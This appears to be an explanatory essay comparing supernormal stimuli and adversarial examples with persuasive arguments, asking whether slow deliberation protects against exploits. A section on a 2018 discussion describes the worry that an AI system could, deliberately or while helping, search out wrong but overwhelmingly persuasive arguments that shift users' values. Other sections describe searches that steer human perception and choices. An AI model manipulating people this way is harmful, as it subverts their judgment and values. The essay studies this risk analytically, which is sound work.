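# Can arguments exploit careful reasoners the way supernormal stimuli exploit instinct?

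## What is a supernormal stimulus, and what would count as one among arguments?

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated or artificial object that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural object the response evolved for. The idea comes from ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, and above all from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen. The standard examples are birds that prefer an oversized dummy egg to their own, and gull chicks that peck faster at a painted rod than at a model of their parent's beak. Other writers have since applied the idea to people, most often to explain the appeal of junk food. Some arguments might similarly win over people who think slowly, check claims and talk them through, by exaggerating whatever those people take as the mark of a good argument.

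### Eggs and beaks

Tinbergen argued that an animal's inborn reactions depend on very little of what it can see and hear, and collected experiments supporting this in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948). A robin defending its territory attacks a loose tuft of red feathers but not a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. A hen runs to the distress call of a chick behind a screen but does nothing for a chick struggling in plain view under a soundproof glass dome. Tinbergen called features like the red feathers and the call *sign stimuli*. The more general word *cue* also covers learned reactions. A cue is an easily sensed feature, such as the call, that a mind uses as a sign of something it cares about, such as the chick.

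An experimenter who knows which cue triggers an instinct can exaggerate it. Dewey (2007) recounts that Konrad Lorenz, working with Tinbergen on how greylag geese roll stray eggs back into the nest, found that a gigantic egg set off the same movement. In the 1950s and 1960s, Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends made about two hundred dummy eggs, some of them square, flat or enormous, and tested them on gulls on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, no gull would retrieve a flat egg, but the gulls would do whatever they could to recover a big one with rounded corners. The evidence on colour is less consistent than the evidence on size. According to the Groningen account, the gulls were indifferent to colour, but in choice tests that Baerends published later they consistently took the lighter of two grey dummies, though they did not reliably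 take a white one.

The beak experiments are more famous, but Tinbergen's later accounts of them were inaccurate. A newly hatched herring gull begs by pecking at the red spot on its parent's yellow beak, and the parent brings up food. Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard gull heads that differed in the colour or position of the spot, and counted the pecks. For decades biologists cited the result as proof that chicks prefer red, but in the original data the chicks had pecked more at a black spot than at the red one. Machteld (2013) tells the story, having been a doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, the Leiden biologist who eventually received the data sheets and models Tinbergen left behind when he moved to Oxford. Tinbergen put the result down to a mistake of method, since he had shown the red model more often than any other, and he adjusted his figures to allow for it. His later accounts moved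 further from the data, and he eventually described an experiment he had never run, in which every model was shown equally often.

ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions with replicas of the old models. When they showed red more often than the rest, it again failed to come first. When they showed all the models equally often, red did come first, and the order of the others stayed as it was. The chicks had simply lost interest in the model they saw most. So Tinbergen was right about the chicks, and the evidence he had offered for it was poor.

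None of this applies to the painted rod, which comes from a later experiment. In 1950 Tinbergen and his co-worker Perdeck reported that the strongest stimulus they could find looked hardly anything like a gull. It was a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near the tip. They did not test this result statistically, but Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-Backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, did so with a closely related species. On average a chick gave the rod 10.5 more pecks in thirty seconds than it gave a control model with an ordinary bill. She then added the rod's features to the control one at a time. The white rings accounted for most of the increase and the red colour for the next largest share, while extra length and thinness added little by themselves. The separate gains added up to 10.95 pecks, almost exactly the gain from the whole rod.

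The white rings are puzzling because no gull has them. Tinbergen and Perdeck had supposed that the rod looks like the parent's beak as a hatchling sees it from below, but Ross-Smith's chicks pecked no faster at a model built to look that way. She found some support for the idea that the rod resembles food instead. Young chicks eat worms and small fish, which are thin, often reddish and ringed or scaled, and earlier researchers had noticed that chicks peep at a model head but peck the rod almost in silence. She could not rule out a third possibility, that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is built. Under either of the last two explanations, the rod's effect does not depend on looking like a parent.

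### Why exaggeration works

An animal that ranks objects by a cue will also rank objects that never turned up while the preference was forming. For a wild goose, a larger egg was presumably never much worse than a smaller one, up to the largest egg a goose could lay. A preference that kept rising with size therefore did no harm, and since no goose ever met an egg the size of a football, natural selection did not correct it. Preferences like this stay hidden until someone or something presents an object that reveals them.

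Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, put this into a simple formula. They describe every object by how strongly it excites each receptor in a sense organ, and they score it by its overlap with what the animal should respond to, minus its overlap with what it should ignore:

d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

Here s is the new object, s⁺ the positive one and s⁻ the negative one, and the dot means multiplying two objects' excitations receptor by receptor and adding the products. In an invented example, an eye has only two receptors, one aimed at the pale background of an eggshell and the other at a dark speckle. The sand around the nest (s⁻) excites both at 0.5. The real egg (s⁺) excites them at 0.8 and 0.2, so its score is (0.64 + 0.04) − (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.18. A white dummy with black speckles excites them at 1 and 0, so it scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The dummy scores higher because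 it differs from the sand in the same direction as the egg, but by more. The score keeps rising in that direction until the receptors reach their maximum response. Ringed plovers do prefer black-on-white dummies to their own brown eggs, although the experimenters tried no other dummies, and Ghirlanda and Enquist call the fit provisional.

Learning can produce the same displacement within one animal's lifetime. Suppose a pigeon gets grain for pecking a disc 6 cm across and nothing for pecking one of 5 cm. Suppose also that each lesson spreads to neighbouring sizes, with a strength of 10 at the trained size, 8 one centimetre away, 4 at two centimetres, 1 at three and 0 beyond that.

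| Disc (cm) | Attraction learned at 6 cm | Aversion learned at 5 cm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pigeon pecks hardest at the 7 cm disc, though it has never been rewarded for pecking at that size. The 6 cm disc looks more like the unrewarded disc, so the pigeon's training not to peck carries over to it more strongly. Psychologists call this *peak shift*. In the classic demonstration, from 1959, pigeons learned to peck at a light of one wavelength and not at another. The wavelength they pecked at most then shifted away from the unrewarded one, and it shifted further when the two training wavelengths were closer together.

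How much exaggerating a cue strengthens the response depends on the kind of cue. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence from insects to humans and found that with cues such as hue, where a change rearranges a fixed amount of stimulation, the response peaks close to the familiar object and is not much higher there. With cues such as loudness or brightness, where a change adds stimulation, the response often keeps rising, and some new stimuli produce a much stronger response than the familiar one. The review also found no difference in principle between supernormal stimulation and peak shift, its counterpart in learned responses, so exaggeration can exploit learned preferences much as it exploits instincts. This matters for arguments because people presumably learn most of what they know about telling good ones from bad.

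Supernormal stimuli have limits. Ross-Smith's chicks responded best to rods 3 to 4.5 mm thick, and their response had declined by 10 mm. Removing a single feature from the full rod usually made little difference, and she suspects this was because the chicks were already pecking about as fast as they could. Experience can also make an animal harder to fool. In the 1948 paper, Tinbergen cites work on a cichlid fish in which a male reared alone would court a silvery ball, while males reared among their own kind courted no dummy, however lifelike.

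In *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, Lee and Livesey (2018) taught volunteers to sort patterns of coloured circles into two categories that differed slightly in hue and size. People who could apply a rule throughout the test ("the bluer ones go here") did best on the most extreme patterns, which were furthest from those in training. People whose rule was usable on only half the trials showed a peak shift, much as pigeons do. People who follow an explicit rule therefore extend their judgments further from familiar cases than people who rely on a sense of similarity. This worked in the experiment because the bluest patterns did belong with the blue ones, but it becomes an error when the feature in the rule is only a proxy for what the person wants.

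Stand-ins are useful as long as they are hard to fake. A gull's red spot gets its colour from carotenoids, pigments that a bird must get from its food, and there is evidence that the spot's size and intensity reflect the bird's health. A researcher with a paintbrush can produce the spot without the diet or the health. A cuckoo chick also fakes a signal, with a wide, bright gape and intense begging calls that can draw more food from its foster parents than their own young would.

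### Merit, force and exploits

An *argument* here is any set of reasons that someone offers for or against a conclusion, such as a proof, a speech or a thought experiment. Its *merit* is how much it really supports the conclusion, and its *persuasive force* is how far it moves belief. Suppose Anna thinks a claim as likely as not, and hears an argument that ought to raise her confidence to 55%, multiplying her odds by about 1.2. If she comes away 85% confident, it has multiplied her odds by nearly six, so its persuasive force exceeds its merit. Arguments also often persuade less than they should, as when readers find a correct proof too boring to follow.

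A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so merit is different from truth. In the case of the red spot, chicks do prefer red, but the experiment widely cited as evidence did not show this.

People rarely assess an argument's merit directly. They rely on cues such as a clear explanation, precise figures, a confident and apparently expert author, or the lack of any obvious reply. These cues are useful because, among the arguments people normally meet, the clear and well-documented ones tend to be better. An *exploit* is an argument whose persuasive force far exceeds its merit because it triggers one of these cues. This definition excludes threats and bribes, which change what people do without giving them reasons to believe anything, and cases where a listener mishears. The painted rod also suggests caution about what an exploit would look like. It might be an ordinary good argument with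 the usual cues exaggerated, or something odd that happens to trigger several cues at once.

The analogy is weakest when it comes to identifying mistakes. A chick pecking at a rod is clearly making a mistake, because the rod never produces food. For an argument about, say, the value of future generations, there may be no such independent check, and people who disagree about the conclusion will also disagree about the argument's merit. In those cases it can be very hard to tell an exploit from a good argument with an unwelcome conclusion.

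### Three claims of rising strength

It is easy to slide from "people fall for bad arguments" to something much more alarming, so it helps to keep three claims apart.

The *existence claim* is that some arguments persuade more than their merit warrants. Hardly anyone disputes it. Advertisers and swindlers make their living from such arguments, and professional scientists went on citing the red-spot experiment for decades.

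The *search claim* is that somebody who generated many candidate arguments and kept the most persuasive could find exploits far stronger than any now known. The arguments people have met so far are a tiny sample of *argument space*, meaning all the arguments that anyone could put to them. The gull work gives the claim some support. Wild chicks had never met a red rod with white rings, and Tinbergen and Perdeck discovered the preference for it by repeatedly varying their models. More recently, search has produced adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a perceiver or a computer model misjudges them. But a response can reach a ceiling, as the pecking apparently did. Ordinary rhetoric may already be near the ceiling for persuasion, in which case further search would gain little.

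The *durability claim* is that some exploits, called *durable exploits*, would keep their force after people had checked them, discussed them and come back to them later. This claim matters most, and it does not follow from the search claim. An argument might be overwhelming on first hearing but fail as soon as someone wrote down its steps, while a milder one might last for centuries because nobody thinks to look where its flaw is. The bird studies are little help here, because the birds were not reasoning and the results differ. Ten Cate's chicks tired of a model they saw too often, whereas the chicks in Ross-Smith's study pecked at the rod faster as they got older, at least over their first two days. Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, who both write on AI safety, have disagreed about whether *deliberation*, meaning slow reasoning whose steps people can write down, check, discuss and revisit, protects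 against exploits.

Much of the interest in the durability claim comes from a proposal called the *long reflection*. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that humanity should first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a low and lasting level, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what it values before doing anything irreversible, such as remaking human nature or settling other star systems. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill treated the long reflection more as an ideal to approximate than as a plan, and emphasized keeping many moral views alive so that better ones could win out. Both assume that better views will win out eventually, given safety, patience and open debate. The existence claim does little to undermine this assumption, because people who fall for a bad argument for thirty years still have time to find the flaw. If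 the search claim is true, the process would be noisier and slower. A durable exploit would be worse, because extra time would not expose it. People would check the argument, keep agreeing with it, reasonably take their agreement as a sign that the reflection had worked, and then take the irreversible step.

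## What makes fast perception and reward-driven choice exploitable?

Tinbergen and Perdeck found the red rod by making models by hand and counting pecks. Researchers now use computers to run the same kind of search on monkeys' brain cells and on people's snap judgments and choices. The search often works, and the experiments suggest why. Those reasons may or may not apply to someone weighing an argument.

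### Images evolved for single neurons

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used the firing of brain cells to select pictures. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a late stage of visual processing where many cells respond to complex things such as faces. An image generator trained on more than a million photographs turned any list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each experiment began with 40 grey textures, each shown to the monkey for 100 milliseconds. The program then kept the ten lists whose pictures had made the cell fire most, and made 30 new lists by mixing and randomly altering the old ones. It repeated this for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours, so a search took at most 10,000 showings.

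Firing rose over the course of 45 of the 46 experiments. The best evolved picture drew a clearly stronger response than the best natural one in 24 experiments, the natural picture did in one, and there was no clear difference in the other 21. For one cell that fired most for photographs of monkey faces and torsos, the search repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with dark spots. In one of the few cases where a photograph drew the stronger response, it showed an animal-care worker who visited the monkeys every day in a mask and gown.

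Ponce and colleagues suggest that the evolved pictures lie further along the directions in which the cells are tuned than anything a monkey would normally see. That would make them related to the plover's black-on-white egg and to peak shift. The pictures would have been hard to guess in advance, because the cue that drives a response may be one nobody has a name for. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little in common in meaning. A single cell might fire for a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

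A search of this kind can also use a computer model in place of the brain itself. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded on one day how a handful of sites in a monkey's cortex responded to photographs. Overnight they fitted a model to the recordings and used it to work out small changes to new photographs, which they showed to the same monkey the next day. The changes were almost invisible. In one set of examples, the first target site had never exceeded 294 spikes per second for the unaltered photographs, but it averaged 514 for the altered ones. A second site averaged 252, above its previous maximum of 223. A third averaged 152, which was within its normal range. Neighbouring sites changed little. The model generally predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed. It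 also predicted that no single alteration would work on every photograph, so each photograph needed its own.

The evidence from human brains is weaker. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes images designed for five brain regions and shown to volunteers in a scanner. Four of the regions responded more to their own images than to images designed for the others, though few of the differences were statistically significant. This comparison used only artificial images, not photographs, so it does not establish a supernormal response. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that an optimised image activated the brain's face area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. However, that figure comes from a model of the brain, which may overestimate the response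 in people as the other model did in monkeys.

A cell's strong firing is not a mistake, and the monkeys only looked. To find mistakes, experimenters need subjects to answer a question.

### Misleading a quick glance

Image-recognition software turned out in the 2010s to have a strange weakness. Somebody who knows the inner workings of a network that labels photographs can compute a slight change to a photograph that makes the network mislabel it. The recipe is to look for a change δ to the image x that solves

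maximise P(wrong label | x + δ), with the size of δ no greater than ε

where P is the probability the network assigns and ε is a limit that keeps the picture looking much the same. The program alters the pixels a little in whichever direction raises P fastest, and repeats. The results are adversarial examples, and in a well-known one a panda becomes, for the network, a gibbon.

Nobody knows the inner workings of a human brain well enough to compute which changes to a picture would fool it. But a change that fools several networks at once will often fool another network that wasn't used to find it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such changes also fool people. The changes were designed to fool ten networks together, each with an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. They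 could move each colour value by up to 32 of its 255 levels, which is noticeable on a screen. Then 38 people saw the pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to cut off further processing, and chose which of two things they had seen: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage.

People made more errors on the altered pictures than on the originals or on control pictures with the same alteration upside down, so image degradation alone does not explain the errors. In another test, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, viewers might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the target label more often than chance, and this bias was significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

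That last result is weak evidence that thinking longer helps, because fast and slow answers followed equally brief glimpses. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered quickly when the alteration had worked and made them confident. In that case, the bias would have caused the speed.

Forced choices are also easy to over-interpret. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people saw patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects and guessed which of two labels it had given. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. An orange-yellow blob that the network labels a bagel does look more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so this is evidence that people and the network use some of the same cues, but hardly evidence that people were fooled. Even that agreement seems to depend on the set-up, since it fell to nearly chance in *What do adversarial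 images tell us about human vision?* once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answer options.

### Smaller changes and longer looks

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, addressed much of the worry that viewers just pick the more distorted picture by asking two questions about the same pair. A viewer might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked, with no time limit, which looked more like a cat. In other rounds, the question was which looked more like a truck. Somebody who always picked the more distorted picture would give the same answer both times, so this habit can't explain why viewers tended to pick the picture altered towards the category in the question.

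The 389 people in this experiment showed a slight bias in the same direction as the networks, even when the alteration changed no colour value by more than 2 levels out of 255. At that size, people chose the expected picture 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Larger alterations had larger effects, but people made few errors when naming what was in a single altered picture, even at 16 levels. So the alterations influenced a choice that nothing else in the picture could settle.

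A better stand-in for human vision produced much stronger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, searched for image changes that would fool "robustified" networks, which are trained on images altered to fool them. These networks are harder to fool, and the changes that do fool them tend to look meaningful to people. The search used no human data. The experimenters then showed the pictures to online volunteers for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal they had seen.

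With the largest alterations in the main tests, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When alterations were designed to make people see a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Alterations computed from an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. The largest alterations measured 30 on the scale Gaziv and colleagues used, while two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. They call these nearby routes from one perception to another "wormholes". Spread evenly over the picture, a change of 30 would move every colour value by about 20 levels out of 255, and random changes of that size don't change people's answers.

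### Does a longer look protect?

In the wormhole experiments, Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found that looking longer within that range did little to reduce the disruption.

The evidence is mixed for viewing times longer than a second. The 2018 pictures generally did not fool people who had no time limit, and Elsayed and colleagues offered two possible explanations. Unhurried viewers may be more robust because the brain has time to send signals back and forth between its later and earlier stages, which the networks used in the search could not do. Or they may be just as vulnerable, but a search against networks without such feedback does not find the pictures that would fool them.

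The wormhole results lend some support to the second explanation. The alterations were no larger, on average across the picture, than the 2018 experiment allowed, yet they affected people far more, even though people saw them for longer. The most likely reason is that the stand-in was better. If so, one search's failure to fool unhurried viewers is weak evidence about what a better search would do. Veerabadran and colleagues also ran a version of the cat-and-dog test with no time limit and alterations of the 2018 size, and people still made more errors on the altered pictures than on the controls (13.5% against 8.9%). They concede that the alterations may have caused some of the difference by covering up useful detail.

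These experiments don't show what would happen if people could check their responses, because none of them gave people a way to do so. The volunteers who saw wormholes could not compare the picture with the original, ask somebody else, or return to it the next day, and the experimenters told them about their errors only on unaltered pictures. A viewing time of 0.8 seconds allowed a longer look but not much else.

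Tests of unhurried viewers also lack an independent check, the same problem that makes an exploit hard to tell from a good argument. Elsayed and colleagues could say that a glimpse had fooled somebody because an unhurried viewer would have given a different answer. That standard is gone when the unhurried viewer is the one being tested, and the researchers note that future work will need something better than human labels. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the wormhole results, argues that looking for ways to fool a robust network amounts to looking for the smallest change in what a picture really looks like to people. If an altered photograph of a dog looks like a crab to nearly everyone, they are wrong about what was photographed but not obviously wrong about the picture.

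### Steering choices with rewards

Perception is fast and mostly automatic. People choose more slowly between options that pay off at different rates, and they can change their minds after every round. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed that a search can find ways to exploit these choices too.

In their simplest game, a player repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. Each choice revealed either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each round, a program set which squares would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so neither was better overall, but it was designed to get the player to choose one particular square as often as possible.

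Such a program needed hundreds of thousands of practice steps, too many to train it directly on people. So Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a network to predict the choices of 484 people who had played the game earlier, and had the program practise on that network. Then 157 new people played the game with the finished program and chose the target square 70% of the time.

The program's tactics were simple. It put rewards on the target square early, until the player had settled on it. It then used up the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player never saw them. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go straight back. The program placed a reward on that square just after these players had left it.

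The players' choices were reasonable, because the target square really was more rewarding in the rounds they saw, and every reward was genuine. Their only possible mistake was to treat what they saw as a fair sample, and they had no way to see the rewards they had missed. Social media feeds that rank posts by how well they hold attention run a similar search over rewards.

Two more games gave similar results. In one, players had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one, and a program chose when the rare ones appeared. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. In the other, a ten-round trust game, an investor could send money to a partner, the amount tripled on the way, and the partner decided how much to return. A program that played the partner to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing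 in the last round. It earned more than a partner who repaid at random. Another version, trained to even out the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap between them.

These exploits worked best on the responder they were designed for. In the two-squares game, the program that had practised against the model of human players got a simple learning algorithm to choose the target only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for a program designed for that algorithm. The drop was about as large in the other direction. People also differ from one another. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 116,715 judgments of ambiguous handwritten digits from 246 people and trained a separate model for each person. These personal models predicted answers about five percentage points better than a model of the whole group. Wei and colleagues then used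 pairs of them to generate digits that two particular people were predicted to read differently. Those people disagreed in the intended way more often than a random baseline would predict.

A model that stands in for people learns from ordinary situations, but a search for exploits pushes it into unusual ones, where it may predict people's choices poorly. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest testing the results on people, retraining the model on the new data and repeating. *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* (2026) describes a related loop that looks for the tasks where a model of human choice falls furthest short of a sensible player, then tries them on people. It settled on a few kinds of task after about six rounds. But this method assumes that people still choose sensibly where the model fails, and an exploit requires a situation where they don't.

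### Conditions to test for deliberation

The successful searches shared four features, and it is an open question how far each applies when the target is someone thinking through an argument.

1. The experimenters could measure the response, finely enough to notice a small improvement. A neuron's firing or a choice between two squares gives them a number within seconds. A reader can report how confident they are after reading an argument, but a search for durable exploits would need to know what the reader believes after months of checking and discussion.
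2. The responder stayed much the same during the search and resembled the one who met the result. Ponce and colleagues saw their cells' responses to the reference pictures fall only slightly over hours of testing. People who have read one version of an argument are different readers of the next, and a group contains people with different weaknesses.
3. Trials were cheap, or a stand-in made them cheap. If an argument takes ten minutes to read, 10,000 readings take nearly 1,700 hours. A model of the reader would remove most of that cost, provided that it still predicted people's reactions to arguments unlike any they had met.
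4. The target had no step at which to check the result. Viewers could not compare the altered picture with the original, and players could not see the rewards they had missed. Deliberation consists largely of such steps, but a check protects people only if it depends on something other than the cue that the exploit triggers.

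## Is slow reasoning a defence, or does it rest on cues that can be faked?

The searches that worked on neurons and quick choices gave their targets no chance to check anything. In a 2018 online discussion, Wei Dai and Rohin Shah disagreed about how much being able to check would help.

### The 2018 exchange

Dai began with the worry that an AI system sincerely trying to help could, while finding out what people most want, in effect search for adversarial examples to their values. A user who asked for a moral argument might get one that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Somebody could also set a system to do this on purpose, and Dai thought the attacker would have the easier job. An attacker only has to see whether the target has accepted the new values, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion, and it is unclear how to teach a machine to do that. But the attacker's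 test is easy only in the short run, because a lasting change of mind takes much longer to confirm.

Dai used to think of human irrationality as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning made him more pessimistic. He came to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, ill-defined region of the inputs they could meet, with a lot of bad behaviour around it.

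Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they do and don't know, which should help them notice strange inputs. He expected quick, intuitive judgments of value to be badly wrong outside familiar environments, but did not find it obvious that careful reasoning would fail in the same way.

Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might reach correct judgments eventually, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. But it could often be wrong in the meantime, and perhaps only the small fraction of people who are especially good at it would ever get there. He also accepted that people have a safety mechanism, which is the confusion they feel when intuition and reasoning disagree. The mechanism fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe, or if one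 is confident enough to override the other. Dai guessed that it often works against human persuaders, with Nazism and cults as possible exceptions, but that it would fail against much heavier optimisation.

Slow reasoning protects people less when a writer can search for arguments that get past it. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's intuition and reasoning each let through 20% of bad arguments. If the two fail independently, only 4% get past both. If they fail on the same arguments, reasoning adds no protection and 20% get through. Even in the independent case, about 400 of every 10,000 bad arguments would pass both checks, and a writer who can find out which ones they are can show people only those.

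Shah agreed, on balance, that extremely persuasive wrong arguments probably exist. He still saw a difference between people and machines, because explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from the one people evolved in, while the adversarial examples that fool machines lie very close to their training examples. This is a good reason to trust reasoning on ordinary problems, including new ones, but a weaker reason to trust it against a deliberate search for arguments that fool it. The image networks also do well on photographs they have never seen, unless someone has chosen the photographs to fool them.

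Christiano did not dispute that some inputs make people behave badly, by standards they would themselves endorse. But he doubted that the comparison with machine learning added much, because the details of the problem and the available solutions looked quite different. He also agreed that deliberating correctly is hard, much harder than manipulating someone's values. He and Dai disagreed mostly about how urgent the problem was and who should work on it. By the end nobody was arguing that careful reasoners are safe, and the dispute was about how much protection care gives and how quickly it fails.

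Another participant asked how a person's values could be wrong, since there seems to be nothing else to compare them with. Dai replied that values probably only make sense across a limited range of situations and give more or less random answers outside it, so it would be odd to treat those answers as what the person really wants. That seems right for a value nobody has ever had to apply, but it is less helpful when someone has followed an argument to a strange conclusion and, after thinking it over, is happy with it.

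### Arguments come in steps

Explicit reasoning offers something a glance doesn't, which is the chance to go through an argument piece by piece. Take an old schoolroom trick:

1. Let a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factorise: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide both sides by (a − b): a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

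Every line of the proof looks like ordinary algebra, and only one is wrong. Step 5 divides by zero, because a equals b. Anyone who checks the lines slowly can find the error and show it to others, who can confirm it, and then the proof is no longer convincing.

The trick is also unusually easy to catch, because readers already know that 2 is not 1 and so look for a mistake. The same slip in the middle of a long calculation whose answer seems about right might go unnoticed for years.

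In experiments, people who agree with a conclusion are more likely to accept the argument for it, and they are also worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, showed how large this effect can be by getting people to judge their own arguments without knowing it. They gave 237 Americans five short logic problems, each with an unstated premise, and asked them to pick one of five answers and explain the choice. Then everyone saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the experimenters told people that they had given a different answer from their real one, and presented their real answer and explanation as somebody else's.

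In the debriefing, 53% said they had noticed the switch, although only a third of those could say which problem it was. Of those who did not report noticing it, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for the right one, so they were not just being contrary. As a result, the share of them with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

Perhaps they did better because they were seeing the problem a second time. To address this, a second experiment, with 174 people, asked for a quick intuitive answer, then for an argument, and only then made the switch. Writing an argument for their own answer barely improved people's answers. On the test problem, one of five, 17% of those who had started with a wrong answer changed it, as did 13% of those who had started with the right one. When the same arguments seemed to come from a stranger,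 people rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for the right one.

Trouche and colleagues interpret this using the *argumentative theory of reasoning*, which Hugo Mercier, a member of the team, had proposed with Dan Sperber in 2011. In this theory, reasoning works best in conversation. Speakers can save effort by opening with a weak argument, because an unconvinced listener's objections will show them what needs fixing. Listeners have to be more careful, or they will end up believing misleading things. People therefore take less care over the arguments they produce than over the ones they receive. If this is right, it is encouraging for deliberation as a defence, because people thinking about someone else's argument are using their reasoning in the way that suits it.

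However, the volunteers were always judging an argument for a conclusion they thought they had rejected. They would have been less strict with an argument for something they already believed, whoever made it. The people who noticed the switch were also more likely to have got the answer right, so the results come from a group that was worse than average at these problems.

The effect is also modest. In the first experiment, people accepted 59% of the arguments for right answers and 34% of those for wrong ones. Learning that one of them accepted an argument should therefore, by itself, multiply the odds that its answer was right by 59/34, or about 1.7. The figure for the second experiment is about 1.9. The puzzles each had one right answer, and the bad arguments came from people who believed them, not from anyone trying to find the most convincing bad argument.

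Moral questions may be harder. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by some members of the same team, in which people rated their agreement with moral statements, such as that an action is wrong if it might harm the innocent. The experimenters then secretly reversed some of the ratings by sleight of hand and asked people to explain them. More than half often missed the reversal and gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite of their original rating. So arguing well for a moral view is weak evidence that someone has good reasons for it, or even that they have held it for very long.

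### Does a true conclusion help?

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander argues that if people are even slightly better at accepting good arguments than bad ones, true conclusions should become more widely accepted over time. He calls violence, stirring speeches and well-made documentaries *symmetric weapons* because they work equally well for both sides of a dispute. A tobacco company, for example, can hire a good film-maker as easily as a health agency can. Anyone who wins with these weapons, he says, wins by luck. Logical debate is *asymmetric* because, in good conditions, the side that is right can offer stronger evidence and better reasons. In other words, Alexander thinks true conclusions have a *truth advantage*, meaning that their truth makes the case for them somewhat more persuasive.

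He requires that the two people disagree, actually listen to each other, and both have chosen to be there. They must respect each other and accept that they might be wrong. They also need an agreed subject, time to look things up, and no audience judging who wins. He thinks this hardly ever happens, and that even when it does, it works extremely slowly. He says he has never changed his mind in a single moment, only through a series of things that each took him part of the way. He calls truth a weak signal that can be picked up only by averaging the impressions of many trustworthy people.

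His evidence is mostly anecdotal. After he wrote an essay against voting for Donald Trump, which he thought had a lot of flaws, some Trump supporters told him it had moved them a little. But other readers replied with arguments for Trump, and two people who had been leaning towards Hillary Clinton said they were uncomfortably close to being convinced. These replies show that argument moves people, which some had denied, but not that it moves them towards the truth, because these readers moved in opposite directions and at least some were going the wrong way. Experiments have since tested the truth advantage more directly by having people and AI systems argue for true and false claims.

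The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that people who don't care about accuracy also have an advantage. They can make an explanation as neat and satisfying as they like, without having to fit the facts, including the awkward ones, as an honest explanation must. He got the idea from his mother, who told him that fast food would always taste better than her cooking because the people who made it didn't have to worry about whether it was good for him.

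The two arguments are compatible. Not having to fit the facts helps a case when people first hear it, but fitting them helps when people check. Suppose a false case convinces 80% of people at first hearing and a true one convinces 60%, and that each check leads 10% of the false case's remaining believers to give it up, but only 2% of the true case's. After four checks, about 55% of people believe the true case and 52% believe the false one.

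| Checks made | Still believe the false case | Still believe the true case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 65% | 58% |
| 4 | 52% | 55% |
| 10 | 28% | 49% |

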